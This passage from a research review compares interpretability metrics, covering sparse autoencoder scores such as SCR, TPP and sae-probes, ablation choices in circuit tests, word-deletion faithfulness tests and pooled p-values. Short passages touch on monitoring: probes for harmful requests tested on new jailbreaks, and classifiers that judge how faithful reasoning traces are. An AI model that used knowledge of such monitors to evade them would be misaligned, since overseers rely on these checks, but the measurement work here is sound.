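Including the damaged SAEs gives larger panels but can make the correlations misleading. The direction score doesn't depend on which latent writes which direction, so an SAE with a shuffled decoder scores the same as the intact one. SCR and TPP should both give the shuffled SAE a low score, and these correct scores lower their correlations with the direction score.

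The variants also weaken sparse probing's result on the negative controls. For single features outside the dictionary, its correlation with directions across all SAEs rose from +0.23 in the standard model to +0.73 when features were 1.5 times as frequent. Chanin suggests that a probe can detect such features through correlated latents if they occur often enough. Frequency can't fully explain the increase, because the correlation also rose to +0.67 in the variant that changed only the strengths.

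### Zeros, averages and activity from other prompts

The three common ways to ablate a component remove different information. Suppose a component in the Mary and John task writes two numbers. The first is always 5 and means "a name comes next", and the second is +1 for Mary and −1 for John. On a prompt whose answer is Mary, the component writes (5, +1).

| Ablation | Replacement | What the rest of the model loses |
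|---|---|---|
| Zeros | (0, 0) | That a name comes next, and which name |
| Average over prompts | (5, 0) | Which name |
| Resampling from a John prompt | (5, −1) | Which name, with a push towards the wrong one |

A circuit that omits this component might do well when the researcher ablates with averages but fail when the researcher ablates with zeros. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) described six choices that define an ablation test and reviewed seven earlier studies, no two of which had made the same choices. They then varied the test for the hand-built Mary and John circuit. The original researchers had reported that this circuit recovered 87% of the model's preference for the right name when they replaced whole components with averages, except at the token positions where the circuit used them.

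Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and ablating at every token position also lowered the scores. Ablating individual connections instead of whole components raised them. The median score was well over 100% when ablating connections at selected token positions, the setup closest to the original hypothesis. Calculating a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gave much higher scores than averaging first and then calculating the percentage.

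Miller and colleagues also showed that the right circuit can depend on the ablation, using a tiny transformer compiled from a short program. At each position in a string, the transformer outputs the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every string. The connection looks unnecessary under resampling, which replaces this information with an identical copy, but essential when the information is replaced with zeros.

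Earlier researchers treated the zero-ablation circuit as the right answer when they tested search methods based on resampling, and the methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used the resampling circuit as the right answer instead, all three methods recovered it perfectly. The apparent failures came entirely from the mismatch in ablation.

### Later tests of the ablation method

Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether circuits specialise by changing the ablation. They had extracted copying circuits separately for four bands of token frequency and for a mixed control. Some connections appeared in the circuits for only one of these five conditions. If the connections found only for rare tokens, for example, carried out a computation specific to those tokens, adding them to the connections shared by all five conditions should help mainly with rare tokens.

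The table gives the average gain in accuracy from adding such connections. The first number in each cell is the gain in the condition the connections came from, and the second is the gain in the other conditions.

| Model | Resampling | Zeros | Averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.122, 0.099 | −0.115, −0.127 | 0.115, 0.099 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.304, 0.282 | 0.127, 0.127 | 0.401, 0.386 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.450, 0.434 | 0.001, 0.002 | 0.361, 0.293 |
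| Pythia-1B | 0.513, 0.485 | 0.001, 0.001 | 0.427, 0.358 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.756, 0.733 | 0.004, 0.003 | 0.141, 0.093 |

With resampling, the connections helped their own condition slightly more, by 0.016 to 0.028, and the difference was statistically significant in every model. With zeros instead, the difference almost disappeared, and Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that it was probably an artefact of resampling.

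The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. Zeros reduced the three largest models to near-chance accuracy, so the connections could hardly help in any condition and no difference between conditions could appear. Pythia-160M gives the strongest evidence for the artefact, because the connections still helped there, and by the same amount in every condition. In the three largest models, the difference was larger with averages (0.048 to 0.069) than with resampling. The difference with averages wasn't statistically significant in any model, but that doesn't show that it was zero. The claim that these circuits mostly do the same thing has better support, because the connections also helped in the other conditions under resampling and averages.

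Ablation methods can also agree closely. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ablated circuits for six tasks in five language models. Across 180 combinations of model, task and circuit, the drops in accuracy from ablating with zeros and with averages correlated at 0.97. Both methods also supported the paper's main conclusion that ablating a task's own circuit lowers accuracy only slightly more than ablating another task's circuit. For EAP-IG circuits, the difference was 0.7 percentage points with zeros and 1.6 with averages.

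The search method made a bigger difference. EAP-IG and another method, RelP, found circuits for the same task that shared only 23% of their combined components, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. The gap between a task's own circuit and the others was also larger for RelP, at 5.4 points with zeros and 6.9 with averages.

Li and Subramani ablated the circuit and left the rest of the model intact, whereas Miller and colleagues mostly ablated everything outside the circuit. This may explain why the choice of ablation mattered less in Li and Subramani's study, since replacing most of a model leaves it running largely on artificial activity. The two ablation methods may also have given similar results because the EAP-IG circuits were so important. If both methods destroy most of a model's accuracy, the size of the drop can't differ much between them.

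Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, gives some support to the idea that sensitivity grows with the amount ablated. The study trains models to concentrate a behaviour into fewer connections, with resampling for everything outside the circuit. Switching to averages had very different effects on three circuits for the Python documentation task:

| Model | Connections kept | Share of all connections | Accuracy with averages |
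|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 0.92 |

The circuit that kept the largest share of its model's connections withstood the ablation, but three circuits in three models are weak evidence. The study also reports that ordinary circuits able to withstand other kinds of ablation generally keep most of the model's connections. A cleaner test would be to grow one model's circuit step by step and compare the ablation methods at each size.

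Tests that keep a circuit and tests that remove it can also disagree under the same ablation. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) applied both to sets of attention heads, using zero ablation. In Llama-3B, keeping only a comparison set labelled "Near-zero" preserved accuracy best on several languages, but removing that set did much less damage than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads can do the same job, or that keeping only the comparison set removes heads that normally interfere.

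### Deleting words or replacing them

Tests of highlighted words involve a similar choice. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the 20% of words that an attribution method rated most important, then either deleted the rest or replaced them with words from other examples. In their illustration, the review "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous seductive" after deletion and "gorgeous a seductive an" after replacement. They compared each explanation with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is how often the explanation preserved more of the model's original prediction than a random set did.

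One study tested attention-based explanations for seven language models on four English datasets, with a win rate of at least 55% counting as positive evidence of faithfulness. Switching between deletion and replacement moved the win rate across that threshold in 5 of the 28 cases. A small change can do this, so the size of the gap between the two win rates is more informative than the number of crossings. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 percentage points.

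The largest gap was for Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another, and it reversed the ranking of two attribution methods:

| Attribution method | Win rate with deletion | Win rate with replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |

Deleting words slightly favors attention, while replacing them strongly favors gradients. On the same task, attention in a Qwen model scored about 77% with either method. On long film reviews, replacement usually gave higher scores than deletion. For attention in Llama-3.2, the score was 91.8% with replacement and 71.3% with deletion. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves an input too damaged for a fair test.

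Adding the random comparison can change the verdict even when the same words are removed. Basu and Chakraborty also scored steps of written reasoning in 120 combinations of model, task and test, using both raw comprehensiveness, with a cutoff of 0.5, and win rates, with a cutoff of 55%. The verdicts disagreed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score passed its cutoff. For Llama-70B on a news classification task, raw comprehensiveness was 0.96, but the explanation beat random text only 36% of the time. Removing almost any text damaged the output, so a large drop was not evidence that the chosen text was important. The number of disagreements depends on the cutoffs.

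### Causes of the split between SCR and TPP

No experiment has shown why SCR and TPP ranked Baker and Li's two SAEs in opposite orders, although Baker and Li's checks make noise, dictionary size and top-N unlikely causes. Chanin's sweeps show that probe training and feature statistics can change how well SCR tracks the true features, but Chanin used artificial data and didn't test whether changing either one can make SCR and TPP rank the same real SAEs in opposite orders.

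The ablation studies on circuits are weak evidence about SCR and TPP, because zero is a normal value for a latent but can be an abnormal one for an attention head. Both metrics also ablate latents by setting them to zero, so the ablation method could explain their disagreement only if it affected them differently.

The most direct candidate explanations for the reversal are that SCR and TPP select latents by different rules and that SCR rewards weakening a signal while TPP rewards removing it. A researcher could distinguish between them by calculating both scores from the same ablated latents. If the reversal disappeared, the selection rule would be the likely cause. If it remained, the researcher could test whether a gender probe still works after the ablation that SCR rewards. Both tests can use stored activations, so neither requires training another SAE.

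| Possible cause | Pattern it predicts | Cheapest test | Status for the SCR and TPP split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | The order changes between runs | Score the same SAEs five times | Unlikely |
| Dictionary size | The order changes when the SAEs have equal numbers of live latents | Remove the least-used latents from the larger SAE | Ruled out for Baker and Li's pair |
| Number of latents ablated | The order changes with top-N | Rescore at several values | Ruled out from 2 to 20, untested above |
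| Share of positive examples | The order changes with the mix of examples | Reweight the stored results | Untested |
| Probe capacity or training | The order changes with the type of probe, batch size or penalty | Retrain the probes on stored activations | Affects SCR on artificial data, untested for the split |
| Data distribution | The order changes between datasets | Score the same SAEs on another dataset | Partly tested, with weaker evidence of a reversal on Amazon reviews |
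| Ablation method | The order changes between zeros, averages and resampling | Repeat the ablation with averages | Untested |
| Selection of latents | The scores agree when both metrics ablate the same latents | Use one selection rule for both | Proposed only |
| Weakening or removing a signal | SCR is high while the gender probe still works | Test the gender probe after SCR's ablation | Proposed only |

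## How to decide which metric to trust

Researchers often have to choose which SAE or explanation to use before anyone knows why the metrics disagree. Some would stop using any metric that fails basic tests. Others would report every score along with the disagreement, judge methods by their performance on practical tasks, or first work out a better theory of the property. Researchers can combine these approaches, and none is enough alone.

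### Dropping metrics that fail basic tests

Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP because each fails several tests that a good metric should pass. A good metric should track the true features when they are known, rise as an SAE trains, and give nearly the same score on repeated runs. Its score differences between SAEs should be larger than its noise, and it should rank SAEs the same way at settings that are supposed to be interchangeable. Researchers build new SAE designs on whichever earlier design scored best, so an unreliable metric can lead them to build on a worse one.

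SCR and TPP fail worst when the researcher ablates many latents, but ablating only the top 10 doesn't make either metric reliable. At that setting, SCR still fell with training in two of Chanin's four SAEs, and TPP didn't track the true directions in the standard artificial model.

The recommendation applies to using SCR and TPP as general quality scores. Someone who wants to correct a biased probe by ablating ten latents cares about the probe's accuracy afterwards, whether or not that accuracy also measures disentanglement.

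Dropping the two metrics wouldn't end the disagreements. Reconstruction error and sae-probes both pass most of Chanin's tests, yet they ranked different Matryoshka variants best for every training seed.

### Publishing the disagreement

Young recommends reporting a range of faithfulness rates from several classifiers instead of a single figure. For Qwen3.5-27B, the range would be 68% to 99%. Readers would then know not to compare the model's 99% with a rate that another study measured with a stricter classifier.

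The width of a range depends on which classifiers the researcher includes, and a bad classifier can widen it without adding information. A narrow range can also be misleading. For hints from the grading system, Young's pipeline and Sonnet gave similar average rates but disagreed on 19% of the individual traces.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose that every new metric for explanation methods should come with an Evaluation Card, a form modelled on the documentation that developers publish with AI models. It has fields for the metric's target property, assumptions, evidence of validity and known failures. In the field for gaming risk, researchers describe how a method could score well without improving the target property. In the field for disagreement handling, they state which property takes priority if two metrics conflict, and why.

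Their example is a card for deletion AUC. To calculate this score, a researcher removes the highest-rated parts of an input step by step and measures the area under the curve of the model's confidence. The gaming risk is that an explanation could pick out parts whose removal makes the input look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses. A related score, insertion AUC, restores the parts instead. If the two scores conflict, the card gives priority to deletion AUC when the goal is to find features the model needs.

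The form also has no field for the direction of a score, so a reader could rank every method backwards. The example card describes this gaming as a way to get a high score, but a collapse in confidence makes the area smaller, and lower is normally better for deletion AUC. The disagreement field is a much better safeguard if researchers complete it before calculating any scores, because otherwise they could fill it in after seeing which metric favours their method.

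For autointerp, van der Ben and colleagues propose a shorter checklist. They recommend that researchers report the corpus, the number of activating passages and how they chose them, the number of random draws, the explainer model and at least one measure of stability. The list leaves out the scorer model and the number of passages that don't activate the latent, even though the mix of activating and non-activating passages can reverse which of two descriptions scores higher.

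They also propose a Stability Check, in which a researcher repeats the evaluation several times, changing only one factor, usually the random draw. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the top-ranked latents overlap at least twice as much as they would by chance. Overlap is measured with the Jaccard index, the number of latents in both top lists divided by the number in either.

The overlap threshold is very lenient. With 250 latents, two random lists of ten share 0.4 latents on average, a Jaccard index of about 0.02. Doubling that index takes only about 0.8 shared latents on average, so a metric could pass even if nine of its top ten latents usually changed. But the ICC threshold can be too strict for comparing whole SAEs, since their average scores can be steady when individual latents' scores are not. Someone choosing ten latents to study needs a higher overlap, while someone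 comparing SAEs should measure the averages again. Van der Ben and colleagues describe passing as a minimum condition, not a guarantee of validity.

### Practical tasks with strong baselines

Another response is to test whether an SAE is useful for something, rather than whether it is disentangled. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) argue that since nobody knows a language model's true concepts, researchers should test SAEs on a real task that is hard to fake. They chose probing and collected 113 datasets, with questions such as whether a headline appeared on the front page.

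They compared SAE probes with five ordinary methods that use the model's activations directly. A careless researcher could try many SAEs, pick the one with the best test score and conclude that SAEs win. To avoid this, Kantamneni and colleagues imitated the choice a researcher would really face:

1. For each dataset, they chose the ordinary method with the best score on validation data and recorded its score on test data.
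2. They added SAE probes to the options and chose again in the same way.
3. They compared the two test scores.

With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't help when data were scarce or one class was rare. In separate comparisons with logistic regression, SAE probes had no overall advantage when some training labels were wrong, and often did worse when the test examples differed in kind from the training examples.

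These 113 datasets are also the basis of sae-probes. SAEBench's most dependable score therefore comes from a study in which SAEs didn't beat simpler methods. A higher sae-probes score can show that one SAE is better than another at detecting concepts, but not that either is worth using.

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reported a similar result in 2025. They trained probes to detect harmful requests and tested them on other datasets and on new jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. Linear probes on the ordinary activations were nearly perfect. A probe on a single latent couldn't fit the training data. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones.

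Linear probes trained on the SAE's reconstructions also did significantly worse on the new requests than probes trained on the original activations, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap between SAE probes and linear probes. After this and other negative results, the team gave SAE research a lower priority.

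Smith and colleagues point out that an SAE could do worse than a linear probe in this comparison and still be working as intended. The language model may not represent harmful intent as one concept, in which case a linear probe could do well by mixing many concepts that the SAE correctly separates. They also found SAEs useful for spotting accidental differences in their data, such as prompts that ended in brackets. Accuracy on a fixed task doesn't measure this kind of exploration, although they think simpler methods might have found the same differences.

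Practical tasks can help validate a metric. If a researcher wants SAEs for steering, the interpretability score should predict which ones steer well, but in the study of 90 SAEs it did so only weakly. Practical tasks can't replace the other metrics, though, because a result on one task may not carry over to another.

### Statistical models and networks of predictions

Two proposals for language-model benchmarks aim to improve the measurement itself. Kearns fits a statistical model in which a language model's size affects its capabilities, and its capabilities affect its scores. In simplified form:

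capability = g × log(size) + other influences

score = b × capability + measurement error

The fitted values g and b show how strongly each stage depends on the one before it. Standard factor models leave out the first equation, so the "capability" they extract is often little more than size. Scaling-law models, which predict performance from size, leave out measurement error. On a large set of published benchmark results, Kearns's combined model fitted better than a standard factor model and predicted scores on tests not used to fit it better than a scaling-law model did.

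For SAEs, the number of active latents and the dictionary size could replace model size. If a researcher fitted such a statistical model to SAEBench's 200 or more SAEs and found that SCR, TPP and RAVEL were still correlated after accounting for both, this would be some evidence that they measure a common property. The statistical model would also need a term for shared methods, since SCR and TPP both use probes and could agree for that reason alone.

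*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026) applies Cronbach and Meehl's nomological networks to language models. Researchers should write down how they expect a construct to relate to other things before they design a benchmark. They should then build and check tests of narrow tasks, combine these into a score for the capability, and see whether that score correlates with other things as predicted. If it doesn't, they revise the tests or the theory.

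A small network for disentanglement might include these predictions:

| Change to the SAE | Completeness | Isolation |
|---|---|---|
| Replace one latent with two half-strength copies | Falls | Stays the same |
| Merge two latents for different concepts | Little change | Falls |
| Shuffle the decoder directions | Falls | Falls |

A researcher could make all three changes to a real SAE without knowing the language model's true features. If merging two latents didn't change a metric's score, that metric would be a poor measure of isolation.

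When a prediction fails, Freiesleben advises suspecting the benchmark before the theory, because benchmark design is still immature. That advice is less helpful in interpretability, where the theory of what a feature is may be just as immature.

### Majority votes and pooled tests

A researcher with several metrics might go with the majority result, which works if the metrics' errors are independent. In that case, if three metrics each score the better of two SAEs higher 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time. If two of the metrics always make the same errors, the majority always matches those two and is right only 70% of the time.

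Metrics that share a flaw can also agree on the wrong answer. Suppose SAE A works normally, while SAE B has a slightly better encoder but a shuffled decoder. Sparse probing, sae-probes and autointerp don't use the decoder, so they could all score B higher. SCR and RAVEL should score A higher, but a majority vote could still pick B, three to two.

Voting also can't correct a mistake made before the vote. In Young's pipeline, a trace that wrongly passed the pattern search never reached the panel of language models. So the pipeline's high faithfulness rate on sycophancy hints is weak evidence about how well the panel votes.

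Pooling the metrics' p-values can overstate the evidence when the tests are not independent. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there is no real difference. Fisher's method adds up −2 ln p over all the tests and compares the total with the value expected by chance, assuming the tests are independent. If a researcher counts one test with p = 0.08 twice, the pooled p-value is 0.039, although the second copy adds no evidence.

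Baker and Li warn that combining SCR and TPP wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They cite a false-positive rate of 17% to 31% for Fisher's method when it should have been 10%. The figures are accurate and come from *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (2025). In that paper, Huang, Jin and colleagues built POPPER, a system in which language models design and run a series of statistical tests of one hypothesis. To measure false positives, they shuffled the columns of real datasets from biology, economics and other fields so that no real relationships remained.

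| Method | Mixed fields | Biology, first task | Biology, second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's method | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
| POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| POPPER without its relevance check | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |

Dependence between tests probably isn't the only cause of the 31.1% false-positive rate. The system ran at most three tests per hypothesis in that set, and even three identical tests would give a rate of only 17%. Huang and colleagues note that Fisher's method also doesn't control false positives if a researcher checks the result after each test and stops once it is significant.

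POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value, e = κp^(κ−1), where κ is between 0 and 1. With κ = 0.5, a p-value of 0.01 becomes 5 and a p-value of 1 becomes 0.5. The system multiplies the e-values and reports a finding when the product reaches 10, which keeps the false positive rate at or below 10% if each test is valid given the data already used. SCR and TPP scores from the same biographies wouldn't meet this condition. Each test must also be relevant to the hypothesis. Without a check for relevance, POPPER produced far too many false positives on the biology tasks, as the table's last row shows.

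A more basic objection to pooling SCR and TPP is that Fisher's method can seem to support two opposite claims. Suppose one metric gives p = 0.001 for the claim that SAE A is better than SAE B, and the other gives p = 0.999. The pooled value is 0.008, which looks like strong support. For the claim that B is better than A, the two p-values swap, so the pooled value is again 0.008.

### A procedure for conflicting scores

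The useful parts of these approaches fit into one procedure:

1. State the claim and what it is for before calculating any scores. "This SAE is more interpretable" could refer to its average latent or to the latents that are active most often. Smith and colleagues warn that the usual autointerp average gives a rare latent as much weight as a common one, so an SAE can score well even if its busiest latents are hard to describe.
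2. Set aside any gap below the metric's noise threshold. If the claim is about a design, repeat the training as well as the measurement.
3. Test each metric on cases with known answers and on scrambled or random controls, using the same settings as in the comparison.
4. Match anything else that could cause the gap, such as the number of live latents, the number active per token or the training data. If several things differ, the result can't be credited to one of them.
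5. Work out which faults each score can detect. Agreement between two scores that ignore the decoder is no evidence about the decoder.
6. If the remaining scores still disagree, narrow the claim to what each score directly measured.

The order matters because there is no point in explaining a disagreement that may be noise. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to classify brain tumours from scans. One version had an extra training objective meant to make its heat maps change consistently when someone flipped or cropped a scan. With this objective, the brightest point of the heat map fell inside the tumour in 36% of scans, compared with 27% without it.

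Of the three faithfulness scores, insertion AUC improved from 0.73 to 0.78, deletion AUC worsened from 0.36 to 0.41, and the third stayed at 0.57. Akter and colleagues therefore sensibly narrow their claim to better agreement with the tumour's location, with no general gain in faithfulness. However, the two changes of 0.05 are no larger than the typical variation between the study's five data splits, and each model had only one training seed, so insertion and deletion may not really disagree. The study also did not numerically measure consistency, the property that the extra objective targeted.

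### The variational SAE

Baker and Li's comparison started from the broad claim that a higher score on either SCR or TPP is evidence of better-organised latents. The procedure shows how much of that claim is justified.

Measurement noise and the number of live latents probably don't explain the gaps. But Baker and Li compared only one pair of SAEs, which differ in more than one training detail, so we can't attribute the result to the variational design.

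Which metric did better in tests with known answers depended on the artificial model, so neither has a strong enough record to be trusted over the other. Anyone who followed Chanin's advice would use neither score to judge overall quality, and would be unable to say which SAE is better organised.

The scores support two narrower claims about professors and nurses. Ablating 2 to 20 latents of the variational SAE did more to correct a biased probe than ablating the same number from a Top-K SAE of equal size. Ablating the Top-K SAE's latents was better at damaging one class's probe while sparing the other's. These claims are compatible because an ablation can weaken the gender signal enough to help the biased probe without removing the signal.

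Even the first claim has little practical importance. The variational SAE's SCR score of about 0.10 means the ablation achieved only about a tenth of the possible improvement. A researcher who wants an unbiased probe should also try a baseline that uses the same gender labels, such as removing the gender probe's direction from the activations. If the baseline works better than both SAEs, their ranking doesn't matter for that purpose.

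### The most reliable score ignores the decoder

Sae-probes is the most reliable metric in Chanin's audit, but it doesn't use the decoder. The two metrics that Chanin recommends dropping, SCR and TPP, do use it.

RAVEL's disentanglement score is a partial exception, since it has low noise and shuffling the decoder lowers it sharply. But no one has checked it against known features, and its high value for the soft-frozen decoder suggests that it may miss faults subtler than a shuffled decoder.

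The choice of score therefore depends on how someone will use the SAE:

| Claim | Best available evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A few latents can detect a concept | sae-probes, compared with a random SAE of the same size | Doesn't show that the SAE beats an ordinary probe |
| People can understand the latents | Average autointerp score with identical settings | Can be high even for an untrained language model |
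| Changing latents changes one fact and spares others | RAVEL, alongside reconstruction error and a shuffled decoder | No test against known features |
| Ablating latents corrects a biased probe | The probe's accuracy after that ablation, compared with a simpler method | May not apply to other biases |

Someone who only wants to monitor a model can reasonably rely on sae-probes, since monitoring needs the encoder but not the decoder. Sae-probes can't be relied on for steering the model or removing a concept, so anyone who wants to do either should test that intervention directly.

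A metric can use the decoder without being as unreliable as SCR and TPP. Both rely on small differences between accuracies, and subtracting the accuracies cancels most of the signal but keeps the noise of each measurement. They also use few datasets. If errors were independent, increasing SCR's class pairs from eight to 113 would reduce its noise by a factor of almost four. Chanin suggests more datasets and better probe training for the whole suite. SCR can also rank a perfect SAE below trained ones, which more data wouldn't fix.

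Another option is to add a decoder check to sae-probes. A researcher could use the dot product from the attribution formula to test whether each selected latent's decoder direction matches an ordinary probe for the same concept. A shuffled decoder should fail this check on most tasks. The new score would cover 113 datasets, but it would need the same tests for noise and on cases with known answers as the metrics it was meant to replace.
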